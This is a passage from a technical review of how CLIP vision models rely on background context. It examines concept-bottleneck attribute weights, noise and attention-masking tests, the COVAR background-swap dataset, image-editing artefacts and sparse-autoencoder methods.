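W is a matrix with one row per category and one column per attribute, and its entry W_cj is the weight of attribute j for category c. Training on the labelled pictures adjusts these weights to raise the probability of the correct category.

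In the last step, a non-core attribute counts as spurious for category c if its weight reaches a threshold γ_c. Each category has its own threshold because weights vary widely between categories. Tian and colleagues define γ_c as the lowest weight of any core attribute. But in the same sentence they describe selecting non-core attributes with weights "higher than any of the core attributes", which could mean higher than at least one or higher than all.

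Suppose a category's core attributes have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and two non-core attributes have weights of 0.3 and 0.95. A threshold at the lowest core weight marks both non-core attributes as spurious, while a threshold at the highest marks only the one weighted 0.95. The gap widens with more core attributes. If a category had nine, and weights were unrelated to whether an attribute was core, a non-core attribute would outweigh the weakest core attribute 90% of the time and all nine only 10% of the time. If the threshold is the lowest core weight, as the explicit definition suggests, this step may filter out very little.

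### How much the threshold and the pictures matter

The researchers tested thresholds indirectly, by using the lists they produced in Spurious Attribute Shielding, a training method that teaches a model to distinguish a category from its spurious attributes. The table shows percentage accuracy on base and new categories.

| Threshold | Base categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 82.95 | 76.21 |
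| 0.2 | 83.16 | 76.60 |
| 0.4 | 83.53 | 76.41 |
| 0.6 | 83.43 | 76.01 |
| 0.8 | 83.28 | 75.30 |
| 1.0 | 83.23 | 74.82 |
| Set per category | 83.64 | 77.36 |

With a threshold of 1.0, the results are identical to those Tian and colleagues report elsewhere for training without the extra method, apparently because no attribute had a weight as high as 1 and the list was empty. A threshold of 0 admits every non-core attribute, provided that weights cannot be negative. This still raised accuracy on new categories by 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 points for the per-category threshold. More than half of the benefit therefore came from separating core from non-core attributes, without using the weights.

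Accuracy also depended on how many pictures GPT-4V was shown. In a test with three adaptation methods, going from one picture per category to 16 raised accuracy on new categories by 2.5 to 2.9 points, but going from 16 to 64 added at most 0.2. This suggests that 16 pictures per category supply most of the attributes that help in training, though rarer context objects could still be missing from the list.

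Replacing GPT-4V with one of three open models lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points. BLIP-2 did worst, and the researchers attribute this to its limited vocabulary and overly broad attributes.

### The reported weights

For four example categories, Tian and colleagues give the average weight of the spurious attributes and the average weight of all attributes. Dividing the first by the second gives what they call the Spurious Correlation Ratio:

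$$\text{SCR}_c=\frac{\text{average weight of the spurious attributes of }c}{\text{average weight of all attributes of }c}$$

| Category | Spurious attributes | Average weight, spurious | Average weight, all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight truck | road, traffic light, trees, street | 82.16% | 54.69% | 1.50 |
| Personal laptop | mouse, coffee, charger, worktable | 77.34% | 46.73% | 1.66 |
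| Mountain bike | trees, road, mountain, swamp | 74.81% | 43.02% | 1.74 |
| Apple pie | fork, plates, dining car, tablecloth | 67.29% | 37.44% | 1.80 |

The categories rank in the opposite order when sorted by ratio instead of by spurious weight. Of the four, the truck has the highest weights for context objects, but its other attributes also have high weights, so its ratio is the lowest. The ratio understates the difference between spurious and other attributes because the average in its denominator includes the spurious ones. For example, if four of 20 truck attributes were spurious, the other 16 would average 47.8%, and the spurious ones would weigh 1.72 times as much.

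The ratio can help researchers choose which categories to correct. On ImageNet, Tian and colleagues applied their corrective training only to the 10% of categories with the highest ratios. This kept 0.92 points of a 1.11-point gain for one adaptation method and 1.19 points of a 1.45-point gain for another. This suggests that the ratio can be used to find categories where the training helps, but the evidence would be more convincing with a comparison to the gain from a random 10% of categories.

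The averages in the table are high partly because an attribute needed a high weight to count as spurious. Suppose weights were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, regardless of whether an attribute was part of the object. All attributes would average 50%, but those above a threshold of 50% would average 75%. The ratio of the two would be 1.5, the same as for freight truck, even though context objects had no special role. It would be fairer to compare the average of all non-core attributes, including those below the threshold, with the average of all core ones.

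This objection applies less to another of their findings. The researchers checked the attribute pool by hand and found that less than 7% of it was spurious. Yet when they ranked attributes by weight, two of the top three for some categories were spurious, such as "sea" and "lake" for a fireboat, or "grass" and "path" for a park bench. If an attribute's weight were unrelated to whether it was spurious, two or more of the top three would be spurious only about 1.4% of the time. However, the researchers present these categories as examples, so they may be unusually clear cases. They also consulted heat maps of the model's attention when making the list, so the selection partly depended on the model's behaviour.

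### What the percentages measure

Tian and colleagues do not state how they turned weights into percentages. The percentages cannot be shares of a category's total weight. If the truck's average covers the four attributes listed, those four alone add up to 329%.

Yang and colleagues normalise differently. Their formula replaces each raw weight with

$$\sigma(W)_{cj}=\frac{\exp(W_{cj})}{\sum_{k}\exp(W_{kj})}$$

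so that an attribute's weights across all the categories add up to 100%. A weight of 82% would then mean that 82% of the road's influence goes to trucks and 18% to everything else. This doesn't fit either, at least if the truck and the bike belong to the same bottleneck. Their eight weights add up to 628%, but the two lists contain only six different attributes, because "road" and "trees" appear in both. Six attributes with 100% each to distribute could supply at most 600%.

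The figures could still be consistent if the bottleneck contained a separate copy of "road" for each category. But both copies would have the same text vector, so they would get the same score for every picture. They would affect the truck prediction only through the sum of their truck weights, and a large weight on one copy would mean little by itself.

A third possibility is that the researchers scaled each category's weights so that the largest was 100%. A threshold of 1.0 should then still have admitted any non-core attribute that ranked first, but it appears to have admitted none in the ablation. The unit therefore remains unclear, and 82.16% may not be the share of a truck prediction that comes from context.

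### A weight is not a contribution

An attribute's contribution to a particular prediction is its weight multiplied by its score in that picture. The weight is set for each category and is the same for every picture, so even when the units are known, the score is needed to calculate the contribution. In the invented example below, a bottleneck with three attributes classifies a picture as either a freight truck or a delivery van.

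| Attribute | Score | Truck weight | Truck contribution | Van weight | Van contribution | Truck's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.22 | 1.0 | 0.220 | 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.022 |
| Cargo box | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.336 | 0.4 | 0.096 | 0.240 |
| Road | 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.525 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.025 |
| Total | | | 1.081 | | 0.794 | 0.287 |

Road has the largest weight for the truck class and contributes 49% of the truck's total. But it contributes only 9% of the truck's lead over the van, because its weight for the van is almost as large. The cargo box contributes 84% of that lead. If the truck stood on a ferry and its road score fell to 0.17, the road's contribution to the truck total would fall from 0.525 to 0.357, but the truck's lead would fall only from 0.287 to 0.279.

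The effect of the road score depends heavily on the rival category. Suppose a container ship has weights of 0.2 for wheels, 1.5 for the cargo box and 0.1 for the road. The same change in the road score would then reduce the truck's lead over the ship from 0.652 to 0.492. The truck's weight for "road" is 2.1 in both comparisons, so we can't tell from that weight alone whether the road determines a prediction.

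Ranking attributes by weight within a category is also unreliable because, in the formula for P(c|x), adding the same amount to an attribute's weight for every category can change the ranking without changing any prediction. For example, raising the weight of "wheels" by 2 for all categories gives it a truck weight of 3.0, above the road's 2.1. Every category's total rises by the same 0.44, so the probabilities do not change. Yang and colleagues' normalisation removes this ambiguity, but the formula in Tian and colleagues' paper does not include it.

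### Many sets of weights, one classifier

When two attributes tend to have similar scores, weight can also shift from one to the other with little effect on the predictions. If "road" and "street" always scored the same, weights of 2.1 and 0 would give the same predictions as weights of 1.05 and 1.05. With a threshold of 1.5, "road" would be marked as spurious under the first pair of weights and neither attribute would be under the second, though both pairs describe the same classifier. Removing near-duplicates helps, but "road" and "street" both remain on the list for freight truck.

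This overlap is common in CLIP. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, compared the text vectors of thousands of concept phrases and found that different phrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Vectors pointing in unrelated directions would average near zero.

The problem goes beyond pairs of similar words. Because the bottleneck is linear, a category's total can be rewritten as

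$$\sum_j W_{cj}\,\big(\phi_I(x)\cdot e_j\big)=\phi_I(x)\cdot\Big(\sum_j W_{cj}\,e_j\Big)=\phi_I(x)\cdot w_c$$

The bottleneck is therefore an ordinary linear classifier in which each category's vector w_c is a weighted sum of attribute vectors. The version of CLIP that Tian and colleagues used represents a picture with 512 numbers. With more than 512 attributes, as there would be for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, infinitely many sets of weights give the same w_c. These sets all have the same accuracy on the training pictures, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

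The starting values and any restrictions on the weights then help determine the result. In Yang and colleagues' method, a phrase starts with a higher weight for the category that GPT-3 wrote it for. They found that these starting weights mattered most when there were few labelled pictures. If Tian and colleagues kept this approach, "road" would start with a high weight for trucks only because GPT-4V had listed it for them.

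In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) took this reasoning further by replacing the attribute vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors, and bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size. They argue that enough random measurements of a picture's features preserve most of the information in them, so the final classifier can effectively reconstruct the original features. A bottleneck's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its attributes mean what their names suggest.

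### Whether the score for "road" measures the road

A weight on "road" shows reliance on roads only if the road score rises when a road is present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP's scores track parts of objects, such as a tail or a wing, in the same way. It compared three sets of pictures for a part: pictures of a category with the part visible, pictures of the same category without the part visible, and pictures of another category that lacks the part. The table gives CLIP's average score for the name of the part, multiplied by 100.

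| Dataset | Part visible | Same category, part absent | Other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (architectural styles) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The scores clearly separated the categories but hardly changed with the presence of the part. In 40% to 50% of comparisons within a category, the set without the part scored higher, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that CLIP infers the concept from the category and its context. They propose a remedy, CHILI, which is designed to keep only the portion of the score that comes from the image region where the concept appears.

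This finding means that the weights for trucks could overstate or understate the influence of context. A picture of a truck may have a high "road" score even when no road is visible, because the word "road" is close to trucks in CLIP's vector space. The weight on "road" would then exaggerate the influence of actual roads. But "wheels" may also score high when the wheels are hidden, because the road and the traffic suggest a truck. Some of the weight on "wheels", a core attribute, would then reflect context, and the procedure would miss it. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested parts, not surroundings, so their results don't measure how often "road" scores high without a road.

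CLIP also has trouble with finer details. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to other parts of its body, which is similar to the purple lemon error.

CLIP also often matches a concept to pictures that people think don't show it. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten pictures that CLIP matched most closely to each of the highest-weighted phrases in their bottlenecks. On average, annotators thought the phrase applied to only 14.1% of these pictures. But many of the phrases were more complex than "road", and some of the pictures were very small, so the figure for simple context objects could be much higher.

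*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such bottlenecks with one trained on human labels. On the CelebA portraits, the task was to predict a person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. Yang and colleagues' method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of label accuracy, slightly above the 0.95 of the bottleneck trained on human labels. But on a measure of how well the concept scores matched the human labels, it scored 0.38, while the bottleneck trained on human labels scored 0.75. Chance is normally 0.5 on that measure, so the absolute values are hard to interpret, but the gap between the two bottlenecks is large.

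They also measured leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information about the category beyond what the concepts' names describe. On a synthetic set of coloured shapes, leakage was 0.81 for Yang and colleagues' method and 0.18 for the bottleneck with human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. On birds, it was 0.01 and 0.10 respectively, so leakage depends heavily on the task. Better concept labels can also improve concept accuracy. A bottleneck that took its bird labels from an object detector reached 0.79, compared with 0.25 for the CLIP-based ones and 0.91 for human labels.

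Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why some labelling errors matter more than others. Many bottlenecks learn their concepts from labels that another model supplies. Write c̃(x) for the supplied label, c*(x) for the true one and f(x) for the picture's features. For standard types of training loss, the supplied labels lead to the right concept if

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f(x)\big]=0$$

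that is, if the errors have no systematic relation to the features. Random mistakes average out. Mistakes that follow a pattern do not, as when a model labels a picture "boat" whenever it contains water. Spurious Attribute Probing has no separate stage for learning concepts, so any systematic error in CLIP's scores enters the bottleneck directly.

To show how a learned classifier can hide such errors, they used a synthetic dataset in which every picture shows one object with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared each bottleneck's learned classifier with an "oracle", which applies the correct rule for getting from true concepts to categories. The oracle can succeed only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after.

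| Source of the concepts | Learned classifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. Failures this severe may be rare in ordinary use, because the pictures showed geometric shapes on a white background, while the detector had learned from natural photographs. But the learned classifiers were almost perfect in all three cases, so their accuracy did not reveal these failures.

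### Which model the weights describe

The bottleneck is a new classifier that learns the matrix W from the task's pictures, while CLIP's zero-shot rule has no such matrix. If most of the labelled trucks are on roads, the bottleneck can learn to use the road score even if the text vector for "freight truck" does not respond to roads. The weights may therefore describe the labelled pictures more than they describe zero-shot CLIP.

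After Tian and colleagues trained the model to distinguish objects from their spurious attributes, the weights of those attributes fell. This suggests that the weights depend on the encoders or the prompts as well as on the pictures.

Ozdemir and colleagues address the objection more directly with a method called EZPC, which tries to explain the zero-shot rule itself. It gives each concept a direction a_j in CLIP's vector space. With v_x as the picture's vector and t_c as the category's text vector, the score is

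$$\sum_j (v_x\cdot a_j)(t_c\cdot a_j)$$

Each term measures how much one concept contributes to one prediction. "Road" contributes much to "freight truck" only if both the picture and the category's text align with the road direction. The method therefore doesn't need to learn separate weights for each category.

The directions start as the text vectors of the concept phrases, which reproduce CLIP's decisions very poorly. Without training, accuracy on a 100-category version of ImageNet was about 1% for categories in the training set and zero for the others. Training adjusts the directions to match CLIP's probabilities while keeping them close to the original phrases. After training, EZPC chose the same label as CLIP for 93% of pictures in the 100-category version and 72% in the full ImageNet. When the researchers put much more emphasis on matching CLIP, unrelated concepts appeared among the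 top contributions, so there was a trade-off between matching CLIP and keeping the concepts' meanings.

Even at the normal setting, some of the top concepts were not in the picture. For example, the explanation for a photograph of the sea included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard". The same confusion between an object and its associations affects the bottleneck's scores.

To check that the contributions mattered, Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten largest from the score and counted how many predictions changed. This changed 845 of 5,000 predictions (16.9%), while removing ten concepts at random changed 70 (1.4%). Some difference was inevitable, since subtracting the largest positive terms must lower a score more than subtracting random ones. The other 83% of predictions stayed the same, which suggests that most decisions depended on many small contributions.

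*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a stronger effect for a newer bottleneck, which had 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction cut accuracy to 12.9%, while removing three random concepts with positive contributions cut it to 47.8%. Keeping only the top three left it at 79.2%. This is good evidence that the contributions identify the concepts the bottleneck itself uses.

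Both tests remove a concept from a sum without changing the image. When "road" is removed from the sum, the road is still in the image and can still raise the scores for "wheels" and "cargo box". Finding out what the model would do without the road requires changing the image.

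## Masking and replacing parts of the picture

To find out how much the road contributes to "freight truck", a researcher can change the road, leave the truck as it was, and score both pictures. Write x for the original picture and x′ for the changed one. The label for category c then loses

$$\Delta s_c=s(x,c)-s(x',c)$$

and the lead of label a over label b shrinks by Δs_a − Δs_b. In the earlier ferry example, the truck label lost 0.010 and the ship label gained 0.015, so the new scene cut the truck's lead by 0.025. Many studies report only accuracy, which registers such a shift only if it changes the chosen label. Researchers can also reverse the experiment. *ObjectCompose* (2024) includes a test that hides the object to see how well zero-shot CLIP can name it from the background alone.

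Unlike an attribute weight, this measurement applies to the original classifier and needs no training. But x′ is hard to make, because something must fill the pixels where the road was, and the fill also affects the model's output.

### Adding noise to one region

The noise test that Singla and Feizi ran on a ResNet-50 was an early large-scale version of this measurement. They located each feature with a neuron from a separately trained network, whose activation map shows the pixels it responds to, and used the 65 pictures of the category with the highest activation. The noisy version of a picture is

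$$x'=x+\sigma\,(m\odot z),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and σ is the strength of the noise, here 0.25. If a model does not use a region, adding noise there should not change its answers.

Singla and colleagues later ran the test on CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides each picture into patches 32 pixels wide. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of a transformer of the same design trained on labelled pictures, for four background features that workers had judged spurious.

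| Category | CLIP, original | CLIP, with noise | Labelled training, original | Labelled training, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead (a sea turtle) | 84.6 | 30.8 | 76.9 | 46.2 |
| Mountain tent | 87.7 | 12.3 | 96.9 | 76.9 |
| Three-toed sloth | 67.7 | 0.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 |
| Police van | 72.3 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 64.6 |

CLIP's accuracy on the loggerhead fell by 53.8 points, or 35 of the 65 pictures. It lost every correct answer on the sloth, although the other transformer still recognised most of the animals. The noise made little difference to CLIP's accuracy on the police van or to the ResNet's on the bullet train.

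These are illustrative examples, and the test used the pictures in which each feature was strongest, so they are weak evidence about the average effect. The masks also have soft edges and can overlap the object, so some of the noise may have covered part of the turtle.

For a fairer average, Singla and colleagues merged the masks of each picture's core features, enlarged the result, and counted everything outside it as surroundings. Across 985 categories, CLIP ViT-B/32 was right on 73.1% of the original pictures, 65.4% with noise on the surroundings and 55.8% with noise on the object. They combined the last two figures in a measure called Relative Core Sensitivity:

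$$\text{RCS}=\frac{A_{\text{surr}}-A_{\text{obj}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

A_surr is the accuracy with noise on the surroundings, A_obj is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies for that average, so the measure accounts for some models coping better with noise in general. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0.12, the lowest of 42 models, while a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.46. Singla and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP transformers are "highly susceptible to spurious features".

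The underlying figures make this conclusion less certain. Noise on the surroundings lowered the two models' accuracy by almost the same amount, 7.67 points for CLIP and 7.75 for the ResNet. Their scores differ mainly because noise on the object lowered CLIP's accuracy by 17 points and the ResNet's by 35. CLIP may have relied on the surroundings when the object was noisy, or it may have been better at recognising noisy objects.

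### Blocking attention instead of covering pixels

Noise and black rectangles also make a picture unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet pictures and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly chose categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its answers changed quickly even when the squares covered unimportant areas. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. A drop in accuracy after such masking may therefore come from the mask rather than the loss of a cue.

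Vision transformers can process a picture with parts removed and nothing put in their place, because they treat it as a set of patches, each with its own vector. Jain and colleagues deleted the vectors of the unwanted patches. The transformer then kept its original prediction far more often, and when the prediction did change, the new one was usually a related category.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) applies a similar idea to CLIP in a method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). The paper's main model, CLIP ViT-B/16, divides a picture into 196 patches (14 × 14) and represents each one as a vector. It also keeps a summary vector, which becomes the picture's final vector φ_I(x). In each layer, a mechanism called attention sets how much information passes from each vector to every other.

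The method first groups the patch vectors with K-means, a standard procedure that puts similar vectors in the same cluster. The published illustrations use seven clusters, which might correspond to the truck's body, the road, the sky and so on. It then blocks one cluster at a time. If A^(l)(i,j) is the raw attention score that governs how much vector i takes from vector j in layer l, blocking cluster k means replacing it with

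$$\hat A_k^{(l)}(i,j)=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if patch } j \text{ is in cluster } k\\ A^{(l)}(i,j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of zero in every layer, so no information from the blocked patches can reach the summary vector, even through other patches. As written, the formula gives the same result as deleting those patches at the start.

With a cluster blocked, the encoder produces a new picture vector and a new cosine similarity s_k to the label's text. The importance of the cluster is its share of the total drop:

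$$\Delta s_k=s-s_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

The method draws a heat map by giving every patch the weight of its cluster. Suppose a truck picture scores 0.270 for "freight truck". Blocking the truck's patches lowers the score to 0.222, blocking the road lowers it to 0.250, and blocking either the trees or the sky lowers it to 0.264. The drops are 0.048, 0.020, 0.006 and 0.006, which add up to 0.080. Each cluster's weight is its share of that total, so the truck gets 60%, the road 25%, and the trees and sky 7.5% each.

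The formula can give extreme weights when a cluster's drop is negative, as it would be if blocking the sea behind a truck raised the truck's score. For example, drops of 0.030, 0.020 and −0.045 add up to only 0.005 and give weights of 600%, 400% and −900%. Blocking one cluster at a time may also miss cues that can substitute for each other. If the road and the traffic are each enough to suggest a truck, blocking either alone changes little, and both get low weights. Finally, like a bottleneck's attribute weights, these weights concern a single label, so the road can have a large weight for the truck and barely affect the choice between truck and van.

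### What deletion and insertion scores test

Agarwal and colleagues checked their heat maps by ranking the pixels of each picture by importance and running two standard tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the most important pixels with random noise, about 0.5% of the picture at a time, until half the picture is gone. Insertion starts with a blank canvas and reveals the most important pixels first. The score for each test is the area under the accuracy curve. A good map gives a low deletion score, because accuracy drops early, and a high insertion score.

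The table compares CCI with Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the picture affects the score and was generally the strongest earlier method in the paper's tests. The last row covers MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, where the task is to find the picture that matches a caption.

| Task | Deletion, Grad-ECLIP | Deletion, CCI | Insertion, Grad-ECLIP | Insertion, CCI |
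|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first answer correct | 0.246 | 0.181 | 0.384 | 0.418 |
| ImageNet, correct answer in top five | 0.427 | 0.328 | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| COCO, correct picture in top five | 0.267 | 0.106 | 0.320 | 0.351 |

CCI did better in every comparison. It ranks regions by the effect of removing them, and deletion measures much the same thing with noise, so some advantage was to be expected. Both tests also depend only on pixel order, so a map that gave the road 40% instead of 25% would get the same scores as long as the truck still came first. The results support CCI's ranking of regions but don't confirm the sizes of its weights.

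*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 heat-map methods on a ResNet-50 and found that their ranking in the deletion test also depended on the filling. A linear model, which multiplies each pixel x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, illustrates why. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by −w_i x_i, which favours methods that take the pixel's own value into account. Adding noise ξ changes it by w_i ξ, which favours methods that use only the weight. Rankings in the insertion test were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the pictures were highly unnatural. CCI's lead over Grad-ECLIP would be more convincing if it held for several fillings.

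### COVAR: the same objects in 20 settings

Removing a region shows whether the model used it, but not how the model responds to an object in an unusual setting. Agarwal and colleagues built the COVAR ("controlled variants") dataset to test this. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they chose 33 varied ImageNet categories, including African elephant, trailer truck, slug and stove, and selected 50 photographs of each. They then used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place the object from each photograph in 20 settings, such as a railway track, a desert, a living room and a crowded market, which produced 33,000 pictures.

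They then made 11 more versions of each picture: four with the object at different scales, two from new viewpoints, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a shift, a crop and a rotation. The full set contains 396,000 pictures.

When CLIP ViT-B/16 had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, its accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the 33,000 pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that feed in streams). Every object appears on all 20 backgrounds, so the average includes usual settings, such as a camel in the desert or a truck on the highway, as well as unusual ones.

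CLIP can mislabel an object on a new background for reasons other than the background, so the researchers also sorted the errors. They computed a CCI heat map for the label that CLIP had wrongly chosen, and outlined the foreground with GroundedSAM, a tool that finds objects named in a text prompt. They classed an error as background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, GroundedSAM's outlines had an average overlap of 0.93 out of 1 with human ones.

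On the new backgrounds, 15.6% of errors were background-driven, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet and 6.7% on the CounterAnimal photographs. CLIP was wrong on 47.8% of the COVAR pictures with new backgrounds, so background-driven errors occurred on about 7.5% of those pictures. Even if CLIP had made no such errors on the original photographs, they would account for less than a third of the 23.78-point drop.

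Most of the drop may have causes other than the background. The largest class of errors, 43.7%, were confusions between similar-looking categories, which an editor could produce by smoothing away a lizard's markings. But the sorting rule may also miss much of the background's influence, because a scene can change a close decision even when the object remains the most important region. The prompt to GroundedSAM also asked for "foreground objects" in general, so a distracting bucket would count as foreground. Similarly, an error caused by a fork beside a pie might not count as background-driven, although the fork is a context cue.

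### When the object shrinks

The transformed versions give clearer evidence about when the background matters. The figures are percentages for CLIP ViT-B/16. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that were background-driven.

| Version | Accuracy | Share of errors that were background-driven | Background-driven errors among all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
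| Horizontal flip | 52.3 | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| Vertical flip | 35.2 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| New viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Changed scale (smaller object) | 25.0 | 33.9 | 25.4 |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object each lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but background-driven errors accounted for about two thirds of the loss from shrinking the object and about a fifth of the loss from changing the viewpoint. For all 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, the share of errors that were background-driven also rose when objects were smaller.

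The rise fits the earlier calculation with likelihood ratios, so it is not in itself a sign of faulty reasoning. It does harm here because COVAR's settings are often misleading.

Some of the rise could come from the measurement. An object that fills 40% of the picture covers about 78 of the 196 patches. At an eighth of its width and height, it covers about one, so it may end up in the same cluster as the ground around it. GroundedSAM may also miss very small objects, and its reported check used photographs of ordinary size. The researchers shrank the object by generating more scenery around it, which also changed the amount of background. Shrinking the same objects on a plain grey canvas would help separate the effect of object size from that of added background.

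### The railway track

Agarwal and colleagues also pooled the predictions for each background and listed the most common categories. For pictures with a railway track, CLIP most often predicted "locomotive", "bullet train" or "freight car", even when the object had nothing to do with trains. In one example, it correctly classified an African elephant on a track at the original size, but classified a smaller version as a freight car. The heat map had shifted from the elephant to the background.

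The lists for the other backgrounds are weaker evidence than they look. "Arabian camel" on the desert list, "bullfrog" on the swamp list, and "vulture" and "airship" on the sky list are all among COVAR's 33 categories, so each is the correct answer for 50 pictures on that background. "Zebra" appears on the list for roads, perhaps because CLIP recognises zebras almost anywhere. By contrast, neither "bullet train" nor "freight car" is among the 33, so every such answer on the railway track was an error.

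Another possible explanation is that the image editor may have drawn a train when prompted for a railway track, in which case "freight car" would describe something in the picture. Checking the pictures behind these answers would show whether this happened.

### What else an edit changes

COVAR's main comparison assumes that the object stays the same. The researchers told Emu2 to "keep the foreground subject intact", but image editors don't always follow such instructions. Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models*, asked Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, to draw new backgrounds around existing objects. It often extended the object too. A bench became a bed, and a swan merged with a rock. They measured this by outlining the object before and after:

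$$E=\text{area after}-\text{area before}$$

with both areas given as a share of the picture. On ImageNet, the average expansion was 0.12, or 12% of the picture. A version that also received the object's outline as an input reduced this to 0.04. COVAR's backgrounds come from a different editor, but its scale versions used Stable Diffusion inpainting.

A realistic edit can still change more than intended. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) studied edited photographs of the retina. With one method, tuned for realism and successful editing, readers judged the original and edited pictures to show different eyes more often than the same eye. Checking pictures by hand can also mean discarding many of them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 edits meant to change an animal's number of legs were acceptable, though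 such edits are probably harder than changing a background.

Cutting out the object and pasting it elsewhere preserves its pixels, but the outline must be accurate. An outline that is too loose includes a rim of the old background, while one that is too tight leaves parts of the object in the old scene. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) therefore uses two outlines, one to keep background out of the object cut-out and the other to keep the object out of the background.

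Pasting can also lower accuracy by itself, but a control can allow for this. *Noise or Signal* (2020) used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories and pastes each object onto two kinds of background. Mixed-Same uses a background from the same category, and Mixed-Rand uses one from a random category. The background gap is

$$\text{accuracy on Mixed-Same}-\text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

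Both sets contain pasted objects, so the cost of pasting should largely cancel.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results for an image encoder trained with a CLIP-style objective, using a linear classifier fitted to its features on the original pictures. Accuracy fell by 6.57 points on Mixed-Same and 18.67 on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 12.1 points. The Mixed-Same drop was about a third of the Mixed-Rand drop, even though its backgrounds came from the right category. COVAR's 23.78 points include any similar effect of editing, because the baseline is the untouched photographs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* controls for this effect by passing the ordinary pictures through the same image model as the edited ones, without changing what they show.

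Replacing the background also introduces a new cue. Suppose the object and the background add separately to a label's score, with background b contributing g(b). Replacing a road with the sea then changes the score by g(road) − g(sea). A single replacement can't separate the effect of removing the road from the effect of adding the sea. The size of the effect depends on the new scene too, since *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object.

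*Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares a Mixed-Same picture with a Mixed-Rand picture that shows the same object at the same size and position, and then compares the Mixed-Same picture with one that has a neutral background. If both comparisons give similar results, the background's effect probably doesn't depend on one particular replacement.

Even a blank background can have opposite effects on different models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested LLaVA and InternVL, which generate text instead of only scoring labels. Masking everything except the object raised LLaVA's accuracy in naming the object from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

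## Finding context features inside the model

Researchers can also look for context features inside the model. They split an image's vector into parts, identify what each part responds to, and calculate how much it adds to a category's score. This can reveal cues that nobody thought to list, whereas a researcher who replaces a road with the sea has already guessed that the road matters. It also leaves the pixels unchanged, so researchers don't have to fill the space where the road was.

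### Splitting a picture's vector into parts

The numbers in a CLIP vector are hard to interpret, because one number may be high for several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained while CLIP stays frozen, rewrites the vector as a sum of a few parts from a long list. It learns both the list and a rule for picking the few parts whose sum comes closest to the original vector. Because each picture can use only a few parts, many parts in the list come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a road.

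Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained autoencoders with a list of 30,000 parts, of which each picture could use 64. They applied them to the summary vector h that leaves CLIP's last layer:

$$h=\sum_j a_j v_j+b+\varepsilon$$

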